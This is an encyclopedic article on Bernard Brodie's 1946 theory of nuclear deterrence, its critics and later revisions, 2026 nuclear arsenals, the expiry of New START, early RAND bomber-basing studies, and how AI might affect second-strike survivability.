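# Bernard Brodie's Nuclear Revolution, Mutually Assured Destruction and Advanced AI

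## Nuclear forces, retaliation and AI: the background

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Its best-known theory begins with Bernard Brodie, an American strategist who argued in 1946 that once both sides could reply to an atomic attack in kind, armed forces would exist chiefly to prevent war. Scholars use the term "nuclear revolution" for the larger claim that nuclear weapons changed international politics, because war between states that can both retaliate cannot serve any sane purpose. The claim holds only if a state that has just suffered a nuclear attack still has weapons left and people able to order their use. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) matters here because it might help an attacker find those weapons, shoot them down or cut them off from their commanders.

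### What the weapons do to a city

A fission bomb splits the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. Physicists express its energy, or yield, as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons). The bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons. It destroyed about 12 square kilometres of the city and killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of that year. The range is wide because nobody knew exactly how many people were in Hiroshima that morning.

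The heat of a nuclear explosion arrives first, as a flash that burns exposed skin and sets buildings alight. The blast wave follows within seconds and knocks down most ordinary structures near the centre. Separate fires can then merge into one, as they did at Hiroshima. Radiation kills people close to the explosion who survive the heat and blast. A bomb that goes off at ground level also sucks up soil, makes it radioactive and drops it downwind as fallout, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away.

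A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a second stage that contains fusion fuel. The design has no fixed upper limit on yield, and the Soviet Union tested a device of about 50 megatons in 1961. Most warheads now in service are much smaller because accurate missiles do not need such large bombs. The American W76-1, a submarine warhead, yields about 90 kilotons, and the W87, one of two warhead types on American land-based missiles, yields about 300 kilotons.

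The distance at which a bomb produces a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of its yield, so the area grows with the two-thirds power. A 300-kiloton warhead has 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. It would therefore destroy about 7.4 times the area (20^(2/3)), or nearly 90 square kilometres compared with 12 at Hiroshima. Fire would extend the damage further, because the range of dangerous heat grows faster with yield than the range of blast. The two-thirds rule also explains why designers came to prefer several smaller warheads to one huge one, because ten 100-kiloton warheads cover about twice the area of a single one-megaton bomb.

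### The carriers and how they survive

Bombers sit on a small number of known airfields, where a missile could easily destroy them, so they survive by taking off before it arrives. Crews on alert can do this within minutes of a warning, and commanders can call them back, which is impossible with a ballistic missile. The United States ended its round-the-clock bomber alert in 1991, so its aircraft would need some notice. Spreading bombers across more bases also helps protect them. The American modernisation programme will raise the number of bases for bombers with both nuclear and conventional roles from three to five, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

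Intercontinental ballistic missiles, which take about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, often stand in silos, underground concrete tubes with heavy lids. Satellites photographed the silos long ago, so everyone knows where they are. Their hardness protects them, because an attacker must score a very near hit, and so do their numbers, because each silo uses up at least one incoming warhead. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), separate warheads that one missile releases towards different targets, weaken that protection. As Kristensen and Korda explain, a single missile with MIRVs can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, and leaders who fear such a loss may feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. Strategists call the absence of that pressure crisis stability.

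A mobile launcher is a heavy vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It has little armour, and a nuclear blast several kilometres away could overturn it. It survives because the attacker does not know where it is, or knows only where it was an hour ago. In peacetime most launchers stay in their garrisons, so the force is much safer once it has had time to scatter into forests, tunnels or side roads.

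Ballistic-missile submarines are hard to find because light and radar barely penetrate the ocean. Hunters must rely mainly on sound, and builders have spent decades making the submarines quiet. Britain keeps at least one at sea at all times. A submarine in port, though, is as exposed as a bomber on a runway, and one on patrol must receive orders by very-low-frequency radio signals that reach only a short way below the surface. Even one surviving submarine can do enormous harm. The Italian daily Il Giornale, in *Gli Usa rialzano lo scudo atomico*, describes the American Ohio class as having 24 launch tubes, four of them out of use under treaty limits, for missiles that hold up to eight warheads each. A submarine carrying 20 missiles with only four warheads each would still have 80 warheads.

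### First strikes, second strikes and the command system

A state can deter an attack in two ways. It can persuade the attacker that the attack would fail, which is deterrence by denial, or that the consequences would be unbearable even if it succeeded, which is deterrence by punishment. American interceptors that might stop a handful of North Korean missiles are a means of denial, while a British submarine that could destroy Moscow after an attack on London is a means of punishment. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) draw the same distinction in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

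A first strike is a nuclear attack on a state that has not yet used its own nuclear weapons, and a second strike is that state's retaliation after absorbing the attack. If Russia hit the American silo fields and an American submarine in the Atlantic then fired at Russia, that would be a second strike. A state has a secure second-strike capability if its forces and command arrangements can inflict unacceptable damage even after the worst attack an enemy can make. Mutually assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which two rivals each have this capability against the other.

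Counterforce means aiming at the enemy's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities, for example at a missile silo in Montana rather than at Chicago. The most ambitious version is a disarming strike, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate seriously. A lesser aim is damage limitation, such as sinking two of the enemy's five submarines so that fewer missiles arrive.

States can also carry out counterforce strikes with conventional weapons. In May 2025 India used them to hit Pakistani air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess to have nuclear missions. Both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional. But when the same bases, aircraft or missiles serve both conventional and nuclear missions, the side under attack may be unable to tell an ordinary air raid from the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

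The nuclear command system consists of the sensors, people, procedures and communications by which a state detects an attack, decides what to do and sends launch orders. Specialists often call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. In the United States, infrared satellites would detect the plumes of rising missiles, and radars would confirm the tracks. Officers would then brief the president, who alone could give the launch order, and the order would travel to crews in silos, aircraft and submarines. An attacker who interrupted this process might prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles.

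Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before the warheads arrive. It saves silo missiles from destruction but relies on the sensors being right. China appears to be moving towards it. Kristensen and Korda cite the US Defense Department's estimate that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars would probably then confirm the satellite report, much as in Russia and the United States, which both require two independent kinds of detection before they authorise a launch. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive, perhaps 25 minutes remain for confirmation, decision and firing, and fewer if it was launched from a submarine nearby. In November 2025 China restated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, which a launch on warning would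 break if the warning were false.

### Arsenals in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in a tally for the Federation of American Scientists, give the same totals but 3,912 deployed warheads. The same two researchers lead both counts, so the difference of 100 illustrates the uncertainty in estimating numbers that governments keep secret.

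The world's total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year, partly because the researchers revised their estimate for Russia.

| State | Warheads in military stockpile | Main carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | Silo missiles, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
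| United States | about 3,700 | Silo missiles, submarines, bombers |
| China | about 620 | Silo missiles, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| France | about 290 | Submarines, aircraft with cruise missiles |
| United Kingdom | about 225 | Submarines |
| India | about 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, a small submarine force |
| Pakistan | about 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft; sea-based missiles in testing |
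| Israel | about 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | about 60 | Land-based missiles, many on mobile launchers |

Most of these figures come from Kristensen and Korda; the British figure is the world stockpile minus the other figures. The American figure comes from Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the annual survey by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. According to the summary, about 1,370 American warheads are on ballistic missiles, 300 are at bomber bases in the United States, 100 are at air bases in Europe, and some 1,930 are in storage.

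The states divide their nuclear weapons among carriers very differently. The United States has no mobile launchers and keeps 400 missiles in silos with one warhead on each, so that an attacker would have to use at least as many warheads as it destroyed. Britain relies on its submarines alone, although it plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's arrangement for sharing American nuclear bombs. Russia and China use every kind of carrier. China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and by the US Defense Department's count it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. Yet Kristensen and Korda believe that China keeps the great majority of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles, with perhaps 34 deployed. If they are right, a surprise attack on an ordinary day would meet far fewer deployed warheads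 than an attack after a month of crisis, when China would have had time to mount more.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian arsenals, was signed in 2010 and expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty covered only long-range weapons and did not limit warheads in storage. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs its base held, so the United States could comply with 300 warheads at bomber bases and 1,370 on missiles.

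Verification had broken down well before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and halted the required exchanges of data. Both governments still said they were keeping to the treaty's numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

No binding limit remains on the size of either arsenal. Russia offered to observe the old ceilings for another year. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect them only as long as the United States did not exceed them, CBS News reported in *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). President Donald Trump turned down an informal extension. In November the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, still expressed regret that nobody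 had taken up Russia's idea, according to the state outlet Sputnik in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

The United States can expand its deployed nuclear force without building new warheads. Its air force says it is ready to put more warheads on silo missiles and to restore the nuclear role of 30 B-52 bombers that now carry only conventional weapons. Reports about its submarines conflict. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported in February that the navy had begun to load additional missiles on some submarines, whereas Il Giornale says the navy could reopen the four closed tubes on each one. Reopening them on all 14 submarines would make room for 56 more missiles.

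Talks have not produced a successor treaty. Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no treaty negotiations. China has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Missile defences have had no treaty limits since the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

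### Three levels of AI

Arguments about AI and deterrence often mix technologies that have little in common beyond the name. Programs that sort satellite photographs exist and have known error rates, but claims about a machine that could invent a new way of detecting submarines are forecasts, because no such machine exists.

The oldest and most modest level is machine learning in sensors and planning tools. Engineers train a program on many examples of one task, such as marking vehicles that look like missile launchers or picking out a propeller's sound from sea noise. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning already contributes to many nuclear command systems. Because secrecy prevents them from being certain, they assume that it mostly supports maintenance, training simulators and the routine monitoring of forces, and that it is not used in targeting or launch decisions.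 The Pentagon wants to go further. Its Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy is a plan to connect sensors and commanders across all the services and use AI to organise the incoming information. Fujimoto and Benz point out that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control into this plan.

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a different, general-purpose kind of tool. They learn from vast quantities of text, code and images, and the same model can summarise an intelligence report, write software or carry out a long series of steps on a computer. Developers call the most capable ones frontier models. Defence contractors have formed partnerships with their developers, and Fujimoto and Benz think such models will probably be added to existing military tools. An officer might then ask a model for a list of options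 and receive a fluent answer whose reasoning is hard to check.

The most far-reaching claims concern hypothetical systems that would do most research and engineering without human help. These might design better sensors, interceptors and cyberweapons, and improve their own successors, faster than human laboratories could. A state would still have to build and test what they designed. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues responded to this prospect by proposing Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage any rival that made an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, much as nuclear states now threaten retaliation. The hypothetical systems differ from current models in degree, since current models already write software and help with experiments, and forecasters disagree about how soon anyone will build them.

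## Brodie's argument of 1946

Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. Within days he put sea power aside and started work on a book about the bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. Four colleagues at Yale's Institute of International Studies joined him. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) covered the weapon and its military consequences, relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and the prospects for international control. They circulated a draft in February 1946, and one surviving copy bears the name of General Dwight Eisenhower, then the US Army's chief of staff. *Time* magazine considered the book the best work so far on what the bomb meant for politics.

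Brodie edited the volume and wrote the two chapters that made it famous. In *Sea Power in the Machine Age* (1941), he had studied a century of naval inventions and found that a new device very rarely makes existing equipment obsolete at once. Zellen, in a 2015 dissertation on Brodie, sees a close connection between this naval work and the later writing on deterrence. But in 1946 Brodie treated the bomb as an exception. Its explosive was several million times more powerful, pound for pound, than any before it, and he doubted that past experience of how armed forces adjust to new weapons still applied.

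### The eight postulates

Brodie's first chapter rests on eight propositions about the bomb, which he called postulates. In shortened form they are:

1. One to ten bombs can destroy any city in the world.
2. No adequate defence against the bomb exists, and the chance of a future one is extremely small.
3. The bomb greatly extends the destructive range of existing aircraft and puts a high premium on developing new carriers.
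4. Superiority in the air protects a country better than superiority on land or at sea, but it cannot guarantee security.
5. Having more bombs than the enemy does not in itself guarantee strategic superiority.
6. The bomb gives saboteurs new possibilities, but people should not overrate them.
7. The world has abundant raw material for bombs, given how much each one can destroy.
8. Whatever the United States does with its secrets, other powers besides Britain and Canada will be able to make bombs in quantity within five to ten years.

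The wording of the last one changed before publication. In the February draft, Brodie wrote that other powers "will be producing" bombs. In the published text, quoted by Homrig (1988) in *Book Analysis*, he wrote that they would be able to produce them, a safer forecast because it doesn't predict whether they will choose to.

Brodie supported his figure of one to ten bombs with the results from Japan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, estimated that the Nagasaki bomb could have levelled ten square miles if the city had been large enough. New York covered 365 square miles, so ten such bombs would leave most of it standing. Brodie claimed that New York would nevertheless stop contributing to the economy and become a disaster area that needed outside help. He added that it would make little military difference if the true number was 20 bombs.

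Some air force officers had tried to play down the bomb by pointing out that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed but replied that this would have taken at least 500 bombers, and that the same 500 aircraft carrying atomic bombs could destroy 500 cities the size of Hiroshima in the same two days.

Brodie based his case against defence on the German V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying about a ton of explosive. Some 2,300 of them hit London in 80 days, yet people still considered the defence a success because the city could absorb the damage and keep working. On the defenders' best day, 28 August 1944, they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England, and four reached London. Brodie observed that if those four had carried atomic bombs, the survivors would not have thought the record good. If a defence has a 96 per cent chance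 of stopping each bomb, independently of the others, it would stop all of ten bombs only about two times in three, and all of a hundred less than one time in fifty.

Brodie thought Admiral Chester Nimitz was wrong about history when he argued that mankind had found a counter to every weapon. After the First World War the British believed that sonar and depth charges were a complete answer to the submarine, but in the next war submarines that were only slightly better sank more than 23 million tons of shipping. People had become used to calling something an answer if it merely reduced a weapon's effect. That standard was too low for atomic bombs, since one or two could ruin a city. Brodie also noted that scientists had agreed that an atomic bomb was possible long before anyone built one, but they had not agreed that a defence was possible.

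Brodie's argument about range depended on what makes a raid worthwhile. An ordinary bomber must carry a heavy load, return home and fly again many times, so he put its useful range at less than a quarter of the distance it could fly in a straight line. A flight that delivers a single atomic bomb is worthwhile even if the aircraft never returns. In November 1945 a stripped-down B-29 had flown nonstop from Guam to Washington, almost 8,200 miles. Brodie took this as a rough guide to the new range and concluded that any world power could now destroy all the cities of any other from bases on its own territory.

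General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, held that an atomic attack was certain to succeed only if the attacker controlled the air. He also thought the bombs so expensive that nearly every one had to reach its target. Brodie disputed the point about cost. If the United States had made 20 bombs with its first two billion dollars, each had cost as much as a battleship, but Oppenheimer expected the price to fall to about a million dollars, less than that of two B-17 bombers. At that price, 5,000 bombs would cost five billion dollars, and a country that needed 500 hits to destroy the enemy's industry could lose nine bombs for every one that arrived. Brodie asked his readers to imagine 3,000 scattered bombers, each with an atomic bomb, flying towards the 92 American cities of 100,000 people or more. He thought even 9,000 fighters on alert might save few of the cities.

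The same reasoning led to Brodie's best-known claim about numbers. If 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy either side's economy, it matters little that one side has 6,000 and the other 2,000, because the extra bombs have nothing important left to hit. Brodie cautioned that governments would build more than they needed because nobody could know in advance how many bombs would be enough. He also acknowledged that the number of bombs a victim owned would affect its ability to retaliate, though it would not determine that ability by itself.

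The Hoover Institution, in a short and hostile assessment of the book, objects that 2,000 and 6,000 bombs are equivalent only if neither side defends itself or reduces the other's arsenal. The objection is sound. Suppose the stronger side uses 4,000 bombs against the weaker side's 2,000 and destroys 95 per cent of them, leaving 100. If nine in ten of those fail to reach their targets, as in Brodie's example, ten get through, which by his first postulate would destroy between one and ten cities. That would be a terrible loss, but far smaller than the destruction of an economy. Brodie's claim therefore holds if we count only the bombs that survive and reach their targets, but it may fail if we count all the bombs each side has in storage.

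In his remaining postulates, Brodie considered how the bomb might prove less important, or might be dangerous in a different way. The chemist Harold Urey had warned that an enemy could leave 20 bombs in trunks at 20 railway stations. Brodie doubted this, because a bomb needed a heavy casing to hold the material together while the reaction spread, and the discovery of even one trunk would warn the whole country. Uranium was about a thousand times as common as gold, and Urey thought 10,000 bombs a reasonable possibility. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, implied that Russia would need decades to catch up. Brodie replied that the Americans had spent much of their time and money finding out whether a bomb could work, and that others could now use one proven method for less than half the price. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, three and a half years after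 the draft.

### The reply to Oppenheimer

On their own, the postulates lead to despair. If an enemy can destroy every large city in a day and nobody can stop it, armies and navies seem useless, and striking first seems the only safe course. In his second chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) acknowledged that many intelligent people had reached this conclusion. Oppenheimer was among those who stressed the bomb's value to an attacker. He had written that atomic weapons were "weapons of aggression, of surprise, and of terror", and that surprise was as much a part of them as the nuclei that split.

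Brodie answered that this was true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had not stated. An army that advances by surprise can seize ground and leave the defender unable to respond, but a surprise attack on cities does not prevent retaliation if the victim's bombs and aircraft are elsewhere. The attacker gains a few hours or days before its own cities are bombed, during which it might evacuate its people but not its factories. Brodie credited the economist Jacob Viner with first seeing that surprise might matter less than people supposed.

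An attacker who expected retaliation would know that even victory would bring it more destruction than any defeated nation, including Germany, had ever suffered. No victory would be worth that much destruction. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, even if retaliation was not certain. Later in the chapter he added that the worse the results of an attack, the more "even a marginal chance of retaliation" would deter.

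A simple inequality expresses Brodie's logic, though he did not write one. Let G be what the attacker hopes to gain, L what it would lose to retaliation and p the probability of retaliation. If the alternative is peace, attacking makes sense only when G is larger than p × L. If the loss would be 20 times the gain, a one-in-twenty chance of retaliation is enough to remove the incentive to attack. The attacker must rely on its own estimate of p. In the draft, Brodie wrote that the chance of retaliation "has to be evident". In the published chapter, he wrote instead that belief in a good chance would suffice. Either way, an enemy may be deterred by a force it wrongly believes exists, but not by one it has never heard of.

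A government that thinks the other side is about to attack will compare striking first with being struck, not with peace, and may prefer to strike even if it expects retaliation. Brodie recognised this danger in a war that had already begun, when each side would fear that the other might use the bomb at any moment and could therefore use it first.

This reasoning led Brodie to the policy people remember him for. He argued that the first step in American security was to guarantee that the country could retaliate in kind after an attack, whoever might win the war that followed. The military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars. "From now on its chief purpose must be to avert them", he wrote, and he saw almost no other useful purpose for it.

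### Forces that could fight without the cities

Brodie's postulates described a bomb that destroys cities and gets past defences, and they applied as much to the victim's bombs as to the attacker's. They did not guarantee that the means of retaliation would survive, so the government would have to ensure that. Brodie complained that the generals still planned for small peacetime forces that would expand once war began, as in 1917 and 1941. After an atomic attack there would be no factories to supply such an expansion. The country would have to fight with the people already in uniform and the weapons already in store, and he wanted those stores "in caves in the wilderness".

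Brodie proposed dividing the armed forces by task. A small professional force would invade enemy territory, and a large citizen army would resist invasion and relieve the ruined areas. The force for atomic retaliation would be separate from both, so that nobody could divert it to rescue work. It would keep its bombs and carriers on many widely separated reservations, underground where possible, with its own communications network. Its commander would have authority to act once he had established with certainty that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because the supreme command might be dead or cut off. Brodie noted that the president, everyone in line to succeed him and the top military leaders all worked in one city, where a single bomb could throw the response into confusion.

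This was a plan for a secure second-strike capability, although the term came later. It differs from launch on warning because the commander would wait until bombs had exploded. Brodie did not explore the risk that an officer who can retaliate without orders from the government could do so by mistake.

Brodie had less hope for the navy, since sea power works slowly and an atomic war might end in days. But he saw a new use for a fleet armed with atomic bombs. If it disappeared into the ocean during a crisis, it would be hard to find and harder to destroy, which would give an aggressor something more to worry about. He was thinking of surface ships and aircraft carriers, though ballistic-missile submarines later filled this role much better.

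Brodie rejected a more popular scheme to break up the cities. Some planners wanted to rebuild them as long ribbons or separate cells, at a cost of perhaps 300 billion dollars. Brodie pointed out that if one bomb could destroy a city three miles square, three bombs could destroy a city of the same area that was nine miles long and one mile wide. At the price Oppenheimer expected, the two extra bombs would cost the attacker two million dollars, far less than the defender would have spent moving the city. Strategists later called this comparison the cost-exchange ratio, meaning the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on weapons. Brodie preferred cheaper measures, such as moving the few industries essential to an atomic war out of the cities and spreading out food stores, medical services and communications.

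### What he did not claim

Brodie's argument was more careful than the version later readers often gave, that the bomb had made war pointless. He denied that the bomb's existence alone made war impossible, since the horrors of modern war should have been deterrent enough in 1939 and were not. He also wrote that if a state could use the bomb without fear of substantial retaliation, the weapon would "clearly encourage aggression". Oppenheimer was right about that case. The conclusion that war between great powers was no longer a useful instrument of policy therefore held only if the victim's forces and command survived, some of its bombs got through, and the attacker believed in advance that this would happen.

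Brodie listed situations in which an aggressor would least fear retaliation and urged governments to eliminate them. One was a monopoly on the bomb, which the United States held at the time. He thought a secret monopoly would be among the worst, for example if a single state broke an agreement to give up the bomb. Another was a large lead in delivery technology. He expected countries to develop rockets at very different speeds. He thought such gaps would matter less than in earlier wars, but he did not dismiss them. He also allowed that a first blow might be so overwhelming that no precautions would save the means of retaliation. He could offer only partial reassurance, which was that the preparations would be too large to hide and the attacker would still have to worry about a small chance of failure.

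Even where retaliation was likely, Brodie expected crises that could lead to war, though the bomb might deter direct aggression against a great power. Adolf Hitler had made his early gains because other governments dreaded war more than he appeared to, and Brodie thought a future blackmailer might use the bomb to exploit the same fear. Brodie also could not rule out reckless rulers, but he hoped that their generals, at least, would no longer believe their country could attack another without suffering heavy losses.

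### Borden's and Blackett's objections

William Borden, a young bomber pilot who had seen a German V-2 rocket pass him on its way to London, published *There Will Be No Time* in 1946. He agreed with Brodie that a country would have to fight with whatever it had on the first day, but disagreed about the targets. Since cities cannot shoot back, Borden argued, a sensible attacker would first strike the enemy's bombs, bases and launching sites, and the contest between the two sides' forces would decide the war. He thought such a war was certain unless the world formed a single government.

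Brodie's position had a weak point here. In his first chapter he said that an attacker had little reason to aim at anything but cities, and that destroying them was practically equal to final victory, provided that the attacker did not lose its own cities in the same way. But an attacker that wants to keep its own cities has a strong reason to aim at the forces that could retaliate. The draft that Brodie and colleagues circulated had a footnote, missing from the published chapter, which said that bombs are generally not used against each other. Brodie did consider that an attacker might try to prevent retaliation, but he expected it to use troops. Thousands of tons of bombs had failed to silence the German launching sites in the war, and only occupation had ended their use. He thought an invasion would be extremely difficult against a prepared country, since the invader would have to land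 everywhere at once and with great speed.

Borden was right about military planning. By 1950 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had given first priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs, and accurate missiles later made counterforce attacks possible without landing troops. Homrig, an American air force officer, finds that every administration from Truman to Reagan put Brodie's idea of deterrence into practice. This fairly describes what presidents said in public, but the target lists owed at least as much to reasoning like Borden's. Borden's larger prediction has failed so far. The world has no single government, and in 80 years no two nuclear powers have fought the war he thought certain.

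The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett made the opposite objection, arguing in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948) that people had exaggerated what the bomb could do. Allied aircraft had dropped more than a million tons of explosives on Germany, yet German arms production kept rising until mid-1944. It would take hundreds of atomic bombs just to equal that campaign. The Soviet Union was larger than Germany and had spread out its industry, so Blackett expected a war against it to be long and to involve large armies.

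Brodie had already granted that ordinary explosives and incendiaries could also destroy a city. He thought the bomb was new mainly because it concentrated violence into a short time. Germany had years to repair and move its factories, but a country that lost all its cities in a week would have no such chance. The dispute was therefore about speed and numbers. Brodie was thinking of attacks with hundreds or thousands of bombs, while the United States had about nine in 1946 and about 50 in 1948.

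Blackett was right about those years. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that the attack would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself bring about a surrender. Blackett's argument lost its force as the stockpile grew. By 1957 the United States had more than 5,000 nuclear weapons, the number in Brodie's example, many of them far more powerful than Brodie had thought likely.

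### The hydrogen bomb and Brodie's changes of mind

Brodie had not foreseen the hydrogen bomb. In 1946 he expected the power of individual bombs to grow slowly, and he thought extra uranium was better used to make more bombs than bigger ones. According to a footnote in the draft, a bomb would have to be about 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb to destroy everything within ten miles. In November 1952 the United States tested a device of 10.4 megatons, about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By then Brodie worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the air force. He and several colleagues there had studied the likely effects of such a weapon before the test.

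The hydrogen bomb strengthened Brodie's argument about the damage a victor would suffer, and changed the conclusions he drew from it. In 1946 he still wrote about invading and occupying the enemy after an atomic exchange. In 1955 he argued in "Strategy Hits a Dead End", published in *Harper's*, that unrestricted war between two powers with hydrogen bombs could no longer serve any strategic purpose. Yet political conflict would continue, and a government whose only threat was general war would have to choose between suicide and giving way. He therefore urged the United States to prepare for limited wars, in which both sides would hold back some of their weapons and pursue modest aims.

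That reversed Brodie's judgement of 1946, when he doubted that two states with the bomb could fight a major war without using it. He reasoned that if fear of retaliation was strong enough to stop them from using the bomb, it should also stop them from going to war. He also dismissed the idea that a state at war would use only a few bombs. The Korean War showed that a nuclear power could fight for three years without using its bombs. But the Soviet Union stayed largely out of the fighting, so the war only partly tested what two nuclear powers would do.

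In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), the fullest statement of his views, Brodie now treated the survival of the retaliatory force as a difficult technical problem, partly because his RAND colleague Albert Wohlstetter had shown how exposed American bombers were. He also became less indifferent to who would win a war, arguing that as long as war remained possible, a government had to care about its outcome because some outcomes would be much worse than others. This gave him a reason to support some damage limitation.

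Brodie also changed his mind about small countries. In a 1946 footnote, he thought it very unlikely that a small power would dare threaten a great neighbour with the bomb, since the neighbour would overrun it and could punish it during the occupation. By 1959 he thought that a small state certain to deliver a single hydrogen bomb on Moscow could give Soviet leaders serious pause. The bomb's greater power explains much of the change, since one weapon could by then destroy a target that would have taken ten in 1946.

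Brodie turned increasingly to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as the continuation of policy by other means. Zellen calls this a conversion and sees Brodie as a Clausewitz for the nuclear age. No policy could justify a nuclear war, and Brodie took this as confirming Clausewitz, though many people thought it refuted him. If war makes sense only as a means to a political end, a war that would destroy the society pursuing that end makes no sense, and a smaller war must still pass the same test. In *War and Politics* (1973), Brodie applied this test to Vietnam and found the American effort there out of proportion to anything the United States could gain. Three years later he contributed an introductory essay and a reader's guide to Michael Howard and Peter Paret's English translation of *On War*.

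Brodie returned to his 1946 paragraph in "The Development of Nuclear Strategy", published in 1978, the year he died. In a passage reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, he said that writers had recently been quoting the paragraph, usually with approval but in one conspicuous case with strong disapproval. He explained that it had always applied mostly to a war with the other superpower. American forces had plainly served other purposes since 1946, having fought in Korea and Vietnam.

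By this time some American strategists feared that the Soviet Union might destroy most of the land-based missiles in the United States and dare the president to respond with what was left. Brodie found this far-fetched. He had come to admire Wohlstetter's work on vulnerable bases but did not accept its best-known conclusion, that the balance of terror was delicate. A leader considering such an attack would have to stake his country on a complicated operation that nobody had ever tried, and Brodie thought ordinary fear of so large a gamble would stop him.

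## How assured destruction is supposed to deter

In 1946 Brodie wanted the United States to guarantee that it could retaliate, but he gave no way of checking whether it could. Analysts at the RAND Corporation developed one in the 1950s. They worked out what attacks the Soviet Union could make, calculated how many American bombers would survive, and priced the measures that would save more of them. In the 1960s the US Defense Department specified how much damage the surviving weapons had to be able to do. Officials could then test whether any proposed force met Brodie's condition.

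### Bombers on the ground

In the summer of 1951, when bombers still carried all American nuclear weapons, the air force's headquarters staff asked RAND where to base them. Bombers based near the Soviet Union needed less fuel and fewer tanker aircraft, but their bases were easier to destroy because they were closer to the places from which the enemy could attack. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) weighed the savings against this vulnerability and the other effects of distance. The air force recalled many of its bombers to the United States and used the overseas bases chiefly for refuelling.

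Distance alone would not protect the bombers for long. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954), in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, found that the planned defences would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) then showed that even Soviet bombers could destroy the force at home. RAND's staff planned many attacks in detail on maps, taking account of routes, winds, fuel and radar coverage. In one, 148 bombers, only a fifth of the Soviet bomber force, fly in low at night through gaps in the radar network towards the 35 American sites that held the main bomber units and bomb stockpiles. The bases get about half an hour's warning on average, and 102 bombs explode on their targets. The attack destroys about 95 per cent of the American aircraft and leaves the rest without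 bombs.

A lucky early sighting would have helped little. With four hours' notice, most American aircraft could have taken off, but at most 12 per cent would have been ready for combat, and a second wave of 100 bombers could have hit the airfields where the others had to land. Adding more bombers to the same runways would not have helped either, because one Soviet aircraft over a base could destroy 65 on the ground. RAND instead recommended some fifty measures, such as radar cover to the south, faster alerts, shelters and spare airfields. It estimated their cost at about 5 per cent of planned spending on the bomber force and its defence.

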